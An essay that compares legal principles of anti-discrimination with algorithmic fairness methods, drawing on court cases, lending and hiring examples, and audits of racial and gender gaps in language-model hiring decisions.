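European lawyers report a similar mismatch. Weerts (2023) compares the EU Court of Justice's reasoning with the assumptions behind fairness metrics in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, whose subtitle includes the warning that the law "is not a decision tree". According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a court may find discrimination in a system that passes a given metric. It may also accept a particular disadvantage that is objectively justified and proportionate.

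The law professor Thomas Nachbar raises a deeper objection in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021). He argues that legal rules are "side constraints", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for limits on how people may pursue their other goals, rather than quantities to maximise. A farm exists to produce food, and as long as it complies with the law, it can concentrate on doing that. If fairness were something to maximise, and also took priority over everything else, every farm's main purpose would be fairness, and producing food would be secondary.

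On Nachbar's account, US discrimination law works like this too. An unequal outcome triggers an inquiry into the employer's reasons, and after that the size of the inequality no longer counts. Courts do not weigh the harm to workers against the benefit to the firm. Readers could use the table of hiring rules to make that comparison, because it shows that the company could raise its impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.79 by giving up 11 successes, or to 1.00 by giving up 18. But the law, as Nachbar describes it, has no rule for how many successes a firm should give up to raise the ratio.

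Part of this objection does not apply to Hardt and colleagues or to Dwork and colleagues, who minimise the decision-maker's losses subject to a fairness condition rather than maximising fairness. That condition is a side constraint in mathematical form. Nachbar's argument applies more strongly to methods that add a penalty for group gaps to the training objective, because those methods treat every further narrowing of the gap as an improvement. The argument also does not rule out anti-subordination as such. Fiss wrote his principle as a prohibition on aggravating or perpetuating a group's subordinate position, and a prohibition can be a side constraint, although it is hard to know when anyone has satisfied this one.

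Part of the objection remains, because group criteria don't account for the reasons behind a decision. Hardt and colleagues show that no criterion based only on group, score and outcome can distinguish some situations that arise differently but produce identical statistics. Suppose two companies have the same table of applicants and hires. One chose its hiring test because it predicted good work. The other had several tests that predicted equally well and chose this one because it kept out more of group B. Every group criterion in this section gives the two companies the same result, but the second has committed disparate treatment.

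## Does a model that is not told a person's group treat groups alike?

A company accused of choosing people by race or sex can easily answer the charge if its model never received either. It is simple to check whether a model receives these traits, but withholding them does not guarantee that the model is equally accurate for both groups. The hiring example above assumed that a score meant the same thing in groups A and B, and withholding the trait often prevents a model from producing such scores.

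### How a missing trait distorts the other inputs

Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, attributes this difficulty to omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks a variable that affects the outcome, its estimates for the other variables include part of the missing variable's effect. Xiang imagines a model that predicts patients' risk of death, so that doctors can choose between treatment and hospice care. The model receives each patient's weight but not their sex. Because men tend to be heavier and, in the data, die more often than women, the model overstates the danger of weight.

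Some invented numbers show how far off it can be. Suppose the true risk of death, in percentage points, is:

$$\text{risk} = r + w + 4m$$

Here r is a constant, w is the patient's weight above or below average in tens of kilograms, and m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Ten extra kilograms add one point, and being male adds four. Suppose also that half the patients of average weight are men, and that this share rises by 25 percentage points with every 10 kg. A model that does not receive m does best by using the share of men at each weight instead:

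$$r + w + 4(0.5 + 0.25w) = r + 2 + 2w$$

The model now counts weight double. For a woman 10 kg above average, it predicts a risk of r + 4 when her true risk is r + 1, so a doctor might send her to a hospice too early. For a man 10 kg below average, it predicts r when his true risk is r + 3.

A related error arises when the same fact predicts different things in different groups. In Xiang's example, also hypothetical, reckless drivers like red cars because they are flashy, while some Asian drivers choose red because it is a lucky colour. An insurer that does not know drivers' race will then overcharge Asian drivers of red cars.

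Suppose a company has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B with a year's gap in their employment. In A the gap usually followed a dismissal, and 40 of the 100 would succeed in the job. In B it usually followed parental leave, and 70 would succeed, the same share as among people with no gap. A blind model trained on 200 such cases, with 110 successes, gives everyone with a gap a 55% chance. If the company interviews people whose chance is above 60%, it turns away all 200, including 100 from B who are as likely to succeed as the people it does interview. If it sets the cut-off at 50%, it interviews all 200, even though those from A have only a 40% chance. A model that receives the trait judges both groups correctly, but only by giving different answers to two people with the same record, which anti-classification forbids.

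The company could instead ask applicants why they had a gap. Where this is possible, it is better than using the trait, and both principles support it. Xiang accepts this point for insurance, but notes that drivers asked why they bought a red car would have a strong incentive to lie.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration with real data in *Algorithmic Fairness*, using a nationally representative sample of American college students. Xiang reports that they found including race improved the predicted grades of admitted students and could also raise the share who were Black. This surprised people who assumed that a college had to give up one to get the other. However, more accurate information about a group helps that group only when the blind model was underrating it. If applicants from B with a gap had done worse than those from A, telling the model their group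 would have lowered their scores.

### Why removing proxies does not restore blindness

Some developers use the trait in training to narrow gaps, then run the finished model without it, which satisfies the equation for blindness. According to Xiang, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* that this method was less effective than using the trait openly, because the model has to rely on proxies. It can also treat people within a group unevenly. If a postcode stands in for race, the adjustment helps minority applicants who live in mostly minority areas and may hurt those who live in mostly white ones.

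Deleting the proxies as well is hard, because many weak clues add up to a strong one. Suppose an applicant's file contains 25 yes-or-no facts, each of which predicts the person's group correctly 60% of the time. If the groups are the same size and the facts are otherwise unrelated, a majority vote among the 25 will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 such facts, it will be right about 98% of the time. Real facts overlap, so each one adds less information, but a real model may have thousands of them.

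Amazon's résumé filter, trained on past applications, had a cruder version of the problem. The company revealed in 2018 that it had scrapped the filter. According to Xiang, it rewarded "chess club" but penalised "women's chess club" and graduates of women's colleges.

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development nevertheless proposed to shield some housing models from disparate impact claims. A model would have qualified if it predicted a valid objective and did not rely on protected traits or close substitutes. The proposal did not define how close a substitute had to be to count, and the department dropped it from the final rule in 2020. Xiang worries that such rules also shield people who want to discriminate. Many different models can produce nearly the same decisions, so a developer with a biased model can often build another that makes the same choices without visibly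 using the trait.

### Two courts on accurate generalisations

If the trait improves accuracy, a court has to decide whether that justifies using it. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), a Title VII case about pensions, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it did not. The department had required women to make contributions from their pay that were 14.84% higher than men's, because women live longer on average and so their pensions cost more.

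Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Court held that the law requires "fairness to individuals, rather than fairness to classes". Many women die younger than the average man, and they would take home less pay throughout their working lives with nothing in return. The Court also rejected cost as a defence because Title VII provides no such defence for this kind of discrimination. It added that actuaries could also find differences between races, and that a law meant to make race irrelevant at work could hardly allow lower take-home pay on that basis.

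The department replied, correctly, that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. If men and women earned the same on average and the fund needed the same total, a single rate would raise men's contributions by about 2.5% and cut women's by about 11%. The Court answered that insurance always involves such subsidies, since unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones and healthy people pay for the sick. It said that only habit makes one subsidy look less fair than another.

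Manhart is a clear example of anti-classification because the court rejected a distinction based on sex even though the generalisation behind it was true. The ruling also removed a burden from women, so an anti-subordination lawyer could support it for a different reason. The EU Court of Justice later ruled similarly on insurance premiums in Test-Achats (2011).

By contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk tool to take sex into account in State v. Loomis (2016). Before sentencing Eric Loomis, a judge had seen his score from COMPAS, the risk tool in the Broward County dispute. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because COMPAS considered his sex. Both sides agreed that men reoffend more often on average, as MPR News reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The court reasoned that including sex made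 the tool more accurate, because a tool that ignored it "will misclassify both genders" (quoted in Xiang). It also found too little proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

The court ruled that judges may not use a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. But Northpointe keeps the tool's weights secret, so Loomis could check his answers about his criminal record but could not learn how much being male had added to his score.

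The two decisions do not formally conflict, because they apply different laws. Loomis challenged the fairness of his sentencing, not an employment practice, and he did not argue that the score denied him equal protection. Their principles are still opposed. A woman who will die young and a man who will never reoffend are both misjudged by the average for their sex, but only the woman could object to being judged that way.

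The reasoning in Loomis is also hard to limit to sex. Recorded reoffending in Broward County differed by race too, so the same argument from accuracy would allow race into the score. Anti-classification rules that out. An anti-subordination lawyer would first ask whether including race would raise or lower Black defendants' scores. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), whom Xiang cites, found that giving risk tools access to race can improve both accuracy and racial equity. This is plausible if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, because an arrest is then weaker evidence of risk for a Black defendant than for a white one, and a tool without access to race cannot correct for the difference.

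### The dispute over what counts as a racial proxy

Almost everyone agrees that a model that is not told a person's group can still discriminate through proxies, but there is much less agreement on what makes a variable a proxy. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, statisticians have no settled definition and courts have been inconsistent. Judges have described location and ancestry as proxies for race, but have declined to apply the term to pending criminal charges or to hairstyles strongly associated with race. Correlation with race does not settle the question either, because someone's online purchases may reveal more about race than a postcode does.

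More fundamentally, the article argues that officials have often used the supposed proxies for race to decide what race a person is. In the 1920s, federal judges had to determine whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white and could therefore become a citizen. The question they put to the Supreme Court mentioned his caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace. If race consists partly of such traits, a statistical method meant to remove race from the other variables assumes a separation that may not exist. The article concludes that a programmer who labels one variable a proxy and another a legitimate predictor is making a political choice, and should have to defend it as one.

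Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, wants to avoid arguing over individual inputs and proposes to measure the output instead. The measure is mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, that a decision reveals about a person's group:

$$I(G;H) = \sum_{g,h} p(g,h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(g,h)}{p(g)\,p(h)}$$

The sum covers each combination of group and decision, and p is the share of applicants in that combination. In Swisher's example, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The result is 0.278 bits, where 0 means the decision reveals nothing about race and 1 means it reveals race completely. If the law set a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits, courts would presume that this model discriminates by proxy, without anyone having to identify the input responsible, and the company would have to justify the model.

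This is a clear advantage over current law, under which a worker is usually expected to point to a particular practice. But the suggested ceiling is lax. The blind rule in the previous section's hiring example had an impact ratio of 0.50, but its mutual information is only 0.046 bits, so it would pass. A model that chose 40 of 500 white applicants and no Black applicants would also pass, at 0.041 bits, because when nearly everybody is rejected, one can infer very little about a person's race from a rejection. Regulators would have to adjust the ceiling for different fields, as Swisher expects them to.

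A lower ceiling brings the test closer to demographic parity, since mutual information is zero only when selection rates are equal. A strict ceiling could therefore rule out a perfect predictor. Swisher does not claim that mutual information is a universal measure of fairness, and would let a company defend a model that exceeds the ceiling. But until the company does so, the test treats an accurate prediction and a disguised racial preference alike. The test gives developers a number to calculate, which *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* does not, but choosing the ceiling is the kind of political decision that article says no formula can replace.

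Xiang prefers a causal test, which fits American statutes better than a test of correlation because they forbid decisions made "because of" a trait. Under a causal test, a developer could argue that using race to cancel the effects of race in the data, such as arrests inflated by biased policing, makes the final decision depend less on race. But developers would have to show what caused a pattern, which Xiang concedes is difficult in a field built on correlations.

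### Models that read names and colleges

Deleting a race field may not hide an applicant's race from a language model, because the applicant's name, college, clubs and writing can each reveal it. Even dialect can be enough. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes how to extract a model's internal race signal from sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English, then strengthen or weaken it to test whether a decision changes.

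The easy solution is to tell the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés, changed only the signs of race and sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In a simple setting, the warnings worked, and gaps between Black and white candidates were close to zero.

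Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the text came from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

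Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

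Since instructions failed, the researchers edited the models from the inside. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference as the direction that carries race. They did the same for sex. Whenever the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction:

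$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every applicant has the same value, b, along that direction. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using names and explicit descriptions. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige.

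Such editing may be the closest anyone has come to blindness in a language model. But a developer needs examples labelled by race and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. The problem of the employment gap also remains, because if the same fact means different things in two groups, the edited model has lost the information it would need to tell the difference. The experiments compared only Black with white and male with female candidates, and most of the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions.

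Later audits found bias in the same direction, though it was usually smaller. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points found in an earlier field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

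Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account, because GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on race or sex. But GLM-5.1, another 2026 model, favoured Black names by 1.6 points. The prompts were short and allowed only a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks had found the least bias in that kind of setting, so a small gap there is only mildly reassuring.

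*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes earlier audits, including one of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. It suggests that which sex a model prefers may depend on how the task and the job description are worded. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) traces the pattern to alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, and that alignment had shifted the models' treatment of disability in the opposite direction from their treatment of race and sex.

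Under anti-classification, all these gaps are wrong, whichever group they favour. Even under anti-subordination, the gaps that help Black and female candidates make a poor remedial preference, because no one decided on their size or checked whether they were needed, and they change when an employer pastes in a paragraph about its culture. The gaps also disadvantage disabled people, whom the law protects too.

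### When treating groups identically gives the wrong answer

All of these audits use identical treatment as the standard. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this standard is wrong for many of the questions people ask language models. For example, Google's Gemini once produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Claude wrongly said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests the researchers reviewed, 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences.

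They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of each set and does not in the other half. Four sets are factual. One question describes a shop that bans headwear and asks which item it could forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion. The other four sets depend on values. One question asks whether more effort should go into recruiting Black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts, and the expected answer is Black Americans.

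Wang and colleagues measured "difference awareness", which is how often a model correctly distinguishes between groups when a question calls for it. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b had scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models were better at avoiding unwarranted distinctions but no better at making necessary ones. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was.

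The case based on the factual questions is strong, because a model that gets employment law wrong is not useful. The questions about values are easier to dispute. A supporter of anti-classification would say that "neither" is the right answer about management analysts and regard a model's refusal to choose a race as a success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest the values in these sets, and advise users to pick the ones that fit their purpose.

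Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the value-based tests on ten models, some of them much newer. They suspected that models recognise differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. So they tried asking each model whether group membership mattered before asking for its answer. The table shows results for the recruitment questions. The first figure in each cell is the share answered correctly when the expected answer favours one group. The second, calculated from the published accuracy scores, is the share answered correctly when the expected answer is equal treatment.

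| Model | No extra instruction | Told to avoid bias | Asked first whether group matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 77%, 44% | 25%, 91% | 90%, 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29%, 95% | 27%, 98% | 81%, 52% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12%, 99% | 7%, 99% | 79%, 63% |

Without extra instructions, GPT-5.6-Luna leans towards helping a group and the other two lean heavily towards equal treatment, so an employer who switches models may unknowingly switch principles. The extra question raises the first figure for every model, as Zhang and colleagues hoped, but lowers the second. GPT-5.6-Luna ends up favouring a group almost regardless of the facts. When the researchers told the models whether group mattered in each case, all three could apply either principle fairly well, getting between 85% and 89% of the answers right.

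## Can anti-subordination be written as a rule that a model can follow?

Anti-classification is easy to state as a rule for a model, because group membership never matters under it. Under anti-subordination, whether group membership matters depends on the group's standing and on what someone thinks the company should do about it. A developer who wants a model to follow anti-subordination has to answer at least six questions before writing any code. The table gives two defensible answers to each question for the hiring example, in which a company has 400 jobs and 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B.

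| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups have lower standing? | Group B as a whole | Members of B who went to poor schools |
| In which setting? | This occupation | The whole local economy |
| Against what baseline? | B's share of this year's applicants | The same share of the company's entire staff |
| How much weight does membership receive? | Enough to equalise selection rates | A fixed number of points |
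| When does the help end? | After five years | When the groups' scores are equal |
| Who has authority to decide? | The company | A legislature |

The choice of baseline alone can shift 100 jobs from A to B. If B should get jobs in proportion to its share of applicants, the company hires 160 people from B and expects 302 successes. Now suppose the company already employs 1,000 people, 300 of them from B, and wants B to make up 40% of its staff after filling the new jobs. B then needs 560 of the 1,400 places, so the company has to hire 260 people from B and 140 from A. It runs out of high and medium scorers in B, takes 60 low scorers, and expects 254 successes. Fiss's ban on aggravating or perpetuating a group's position could support either the first plan, which stops adding to the imbalance, or the second, which undoes it.

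The weight matters just as much. Suppose the company ranks applicants by

$$\text{priority} = p + w \cdot b$$

where p is the applicant's chance of success, b is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and w is the weight. With w below 0.3, the company makes the same choices as the blind rule, 300 from A and 100 from B. Between 0.3 and 0.6, medium scorers in B outrank high scorers in A, and the company hires 200 from each group. Above 0.6, even low scorers in B outrank everyone in A, and A gets nothing. With finer scores the numbers would change more gradually, but somebody would still have to explain why w should be 0.4 and not 0.2.

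In *An Anti-subordination Approach to Fair Classification*, Keswani and Celis say that a selection policy satisfies anti-subordination if it does not subordinate any group and does not propagate or enable existing subordination. This general definition doesn't settle the question, because supporters of the 160-job plan and of the 260-job plan could both claim that their plan satisfies it.

### How Keswani and Celis sort fairness methods

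In their survey *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, Keswani and Celis (2024) put nearly all popular fairness methods under anti-classification, including equal selection rates and equal error rates as well as blind models. They reason that all of these methods try to make either the decision process or its results independent of the protected trait, on the view that only individual merit should count.

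This is an unusual way to sort them, as Keswani and Celis acknowledge, because equal rates often require a separate cut-off for each group. The label still fits in one respect, because a parity rule requires only equality between groups, regardless of what happened to either group beforehand.

Keswani and Celis then argue that these methods fail in the same ways as colour-blind policies. For example, a measure that looks neutral can overlook what people have to do to get a favourable decision. Applicants retake tests or open new credit lines to improve their chances, and the burden is often greater for members of marginalised groups. Keswani and Celis cite Estornell and colleagues, who found that once people can adjust their records, a model trained for fairness can end up with a larger gap between groups than one trained without a fairness constraint. In their own earlier work, Keswani and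 Celis found that equal selection rates still left minority applicants with a greater burden, and that selecting them at a higher rate than the majority could even it out.

Another failing is a narrow view of consequences. After Brown, white families in the South turned to new private schools, and districts that integrated their schools dismissed many qualified Black teachers. Keswani and Celis see a parallel in Hu and Chen's result that tightening a standard fairness constraint can leave the protected group worse off. Keswani and Celis also worry that a fairness test can make a system look acceptable when nobody should be using it. Their example is Patternizr, a New York police tool that its developers could advertise as unbiased while the larger problems of predictive policing remained.

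Keswani and Celis describe these as failures in practice, but much of their evidence about algorithms comes from mathematical models and simulations. Their field evidence is more mixed. Bleemer studied the end of race-based admissions at the University of California, which instead guaranteed places to the top 4% of students in each district. Under-represented minorities earned fewer degrees and lower wages after the change, which counts against neutral substitutes. But Rodolfa and colleagues found that ordinary fairness methods reduced unequal outcomes with little loss of accuracy in several real applications, though this doesn't show whether the methods improve people's lives.

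### When extra approvals do harm

Keswani and Celis rely heavily on an older result about lending. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a group's credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness criterion. They assumed that a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. For someone with a chance ρ of repaying, the expected change is

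$$\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho)$$

This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. In one version of the model, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money only if ρ is above 0.8. A bank that cares only about profit therefore stops lending before its loans start to hurt the average borrower. Loans to people with ρ between two-thirds and 0.8 help them on average but lose the bank money, and loans to people with a lower ρ hurt both.

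Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. If the bank approved only the first 10, the group's total score would rise by 525 points. Approving the next 20 as well would increase the gain to 675. Each further approval would reduce it by 37.5 points, leaving no gain after the 48th approval. If the bank had to match a 60% approval rate in another group, it would approve 60 people and lower the disadvantaged group's average score by 4.5 points.

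A bank that must use the same rate for both groups is likely to overshoot in this way when the disadvantaged group is small. It picks the rate that earns the most across all its customers, which will be close to the most profitable rate for the larger group.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing Black with non-Hispanic white borrowers. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, but requiring equal true positive rates did not. When they raised that ratio to ten to one, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and neither requirement lowered the group's average.

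This shows that equal rates can backfire, but not how often they do. Liu and colleagues assumed the gains and losses in points rather than measuring them. They also treated refusal as harmless, though someone who cannot borrow to buy a car may lose a job. If the bank underestimates how often a group repays, as supporters of anti-subordination often suspect, more of the extra loans go to people who will repay. Liu and colleagues found that such errors narrow the range of cases in which fairness criteria do harm.

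They also proposed a rule that drops parity altogether and aims directly at the group's future:

$$\max_{\tau}\; \Delta\mu_B(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_{\max} - U(\tau) < \delta$$

Here τ is the lending policy, Δμ_B is the change in the average score of the disadvantaged group (written as B to match the hiring example), U is the bank's profit, and δ is the most profit the bank will give up. In the example with 100 applicants, the bank would approve 30 people if δ were large enough, but would reject the other 70 however large δ was.

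This formula is probably closer to an anti-subordination rule than any other discussed so far. It names the group it is meant to help, so unlike the parity criteria, it changes if the two groups swap places. It also measures progress from the group's present position and limits the cost. But someone still has to choose the group and δ, and the formula has no end date. It also needs a reliable forecast of how a loan will affect the borrower.

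Later researchers have worked on that forecasting problem. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes training a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping its later effects within set limits. *FairSense* (2025) uses simulation, because a lending system that meets demographic parity at launch can become unfair as its decisions change people's credit scores.

The same concern applies to the plan to hire 260 people from group B. The company expects 48 of the 60 low scorers in the plan to fail. The plan could hurt many of the people it favours if failing in a job damages their record, as a default damages a credit score, but it could help them if even a short time in the job gives them useful experience. We can't tell which is true from the hiring table alone.

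### Changing scores, or changing the process around them

Keswani and Celis make three proposals:

- Developers should estimate a model's later effects, even with simple simulations.
- They should sometimes select a disadvantaged group at a rate above parity.
- They should question whether to automate a decision at all.

In the hiring example, if B's selection rate were 1.25 times A's, A would get about 218 jobs and B about 182. Keswani and Celis don't say how far above parity a developer should go, and they expect the answer to differ between applications. They also concede that fully satisfying anti-subordination remains an open problem.

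Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, are more willing to change the scores. Reparation usually means that a wrongdoer makes amends to its victims, as some states have done after wars. Applying the idea to software, Davis and her coauthors argue that a model should direct resources to groups that society has denied them. Under their proposal, Amazon's résumé filter would have added points for women, trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps taken points off for stereotypical signs of white masculinity. A court's risk tool could require a higher score before it rated a Black defendant as high risk. If a hiring tool could not achieve these aims, they would prefer that the employer not use machine learning.

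Marking down stereotypical signs of white masculinity seems hard to defend even under anti-subordination, because it would also penalise a woman whose CV contained them. The proposal also gives no method for setting the number of points. *Algorithmic Reparation* offers more on who should have authority. It recommends that professional archivists help choose the training data and that affected communities help design the tools. Its examples include Data for Black Lives, a network of activists and engineers that was reportedly training former prisoners in data science.

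The programme is still developing. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, observes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. This disagreement matters if a developer has to build reparations into a product. Davis and Williams (2026) have since expanded the argument into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*, which replaces fairness with repair and redress as the aim of algorithmic ethics.

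Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, would often leave the score alone and change what surrounds it. He points out that even a perfect predictor of reoffending would send more Black than white defendants to jail before trial, because past and present discrimination has produced real differences in risk. Adjusting the predictor's error rates can't help when it makes no errors. Green therefore recommends three steps:

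1. Ask whether the gap in the data reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual fairness methods are appropriate.
2. Look for reforms before the decision, which reduce the gap, and after it, which reduce the harm to those who do badly.
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.

For pretrial detention, an earlier reform might improve access to housing and education, and a later one might give high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and that reoffending did not rise there. Algorithms could still help, for instance by finding people who need support or speeding up the clearing of old criminal records.

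In the hiring example, the company could train medium scorers from both groups before hiring anyone. If that raised their chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the company would have 700 equally promising applicants. It could then hire 160 people from B without losing any expected successes. The blind lottery among those 700 would still give B only about 114 jobs. The company would have to train the low scorers too to close the gap without looking at anyone's group.

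Green's approach avoids much of the conflict between the principles, because an anti-classification lawyer has little reason to object to a company opening training to everyone. It is less useful to a manager who has to fill 400 jobs next week. Green admits that it provides "a compass" and not a precise roadmap, and that people will disagree about which hierarchies are unjust. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in deciding which ones are. The mathematical conflict between fairness criteria remains as long as base rates differ, although it matters less.

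### Who pays, who decides and when it stops

A rule that helps B as a whole will help some people who don't need it. Suppose half of B's medium scorers went to excellent schools. When the company moves from 100 hires to 160, about 30 of the 60 extra jobs go to them, while low scorers in A who went to the same poor schools as most of B get none. Defenders correctly reply that anti-classification also relies on categories, since nobody can forbid the use of race without deciding what counts as race, but a mistake about a category does more damage when jobs depend on it. A better reply is to use finer categories. Keswani and Celis recommend treating harm to intersectional groups, such as Black women, separately from harm to each larger group, and a company could also count schooling or family income directly.

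Singling people out for help can also stigmatise them, as Justice Douglas warned. Green cites the legal scholar Martha Minow, who treats this as one half of a "dilemma of difference". The other half is that treating everyone alike can preserve the effects of past exclusion. Changing the process before the decision partly avoids the stigma, since nobody receives a lower cut-off.

The objection about harm to individuals is harder to answer. The 60 high scorers in A who lose jobs under equal selection rates are not responsible for B's schools. Davis and colleagues reply that structural harm rarely has an identifiable culprit, so requiring one would leave most of it without a remedy. Capellà i Ricart (2024), in *Antisubordinación y discriminación algorítmica*, adds that discrimination injures a group's position in the community as well as particular people, and that remedies for individual cases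 miss this larger harm. Defenders can also point out that the blind rule turns away 90 people in B who would have succeeded.

These replies give society a reason to act, but they don't explain why those 60 applicants should lose their places. The company could instead keep all 300 hires from A and create 60 extra jobs for medium scorers in B. That would raise the impact ratio to 0.8 without anyone losing a place, but the company would have to pay 60 more salaries and could expect only 30 of the extra hires to succeed. Many companies could not afford this, and a college or a landlord with a fixed number of places could not do it at all.

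A private developer also seems a poor judge of which groups have lower standing. Nobody elected it, it may sell the same model in countries with different histories, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Defenders of anti-subordination reply that a developer who chooses a blind model also decides for everyone, and leaves existing disadvantage in place. This reply is partly persuasive, but a blind model at least does not require the developer to rank groups. Green would make such decisions democratically, including whether to use an algorithm at all. Keswani and Celis also want public participation, but they give designers a crucial role in working out which kinds of representation are feasible, so the developer would still do some of the ranking.

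Finally, critics object that this help has no natural end, and American judges have asked for one. A fixed period is easy to program but may have little to do with how long the disadvantage lasts. If the company stopped after five years and the schools had not improved, the blind rule would again hire 100 people from B in the sixth year. Defenders say this is a reason to continue, since anti-classification sets no date by which the disadvantage must end. The company could instead stop when the two groups' scores were equal, but equal scores depend mostly on schools it does not run.

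## When does the US Constitution let a public body favour a group?

Unlike a private company, a state agency that used the model in the hiring example would have to satisfy the Equal Protection Clause. A court would ask whether the agency used race on purpose and, if so, whether it had a reason that judges accept. Judges never accepted many reasons, and they now accept very few.

### Purpose and unequal results

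Washington v. Davis (1976) concerned a verbal test much like the one in Fiss's argument. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., failed it about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate equal protection, and that a challenger must show that the government meant to discriminate. According to *Affirmative Algorithms*, the justices feared that the opposite rule could invalidate "a whole range of tax, welfare, public service, regulatory, and licensing statutes". The ruling was contrary to the group-disadvantaging principle that Fiss published the same year.

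Three years later, in Personnel Administrator v. Feeney, the Court held that lawmakers can know about a gap without intending it. Massachusetts ranked military veterans who passed a civil service exam above all other passing candidates, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score for one job but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislature almost certainly knew how the law would affect women, but the Court upheld it because the state had adopted it "in spite of" that effect, not "because of" it.

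A state agency could therefore follow the blind rule in the hiring example, even after an audit reported an impact ratio of 0.50. But it would violate the Constitution if it had picked the model to keep B out. Under Arlington Heights (1977), a challenger has to show that race was a motivating factor, though not that it was the only or main one.

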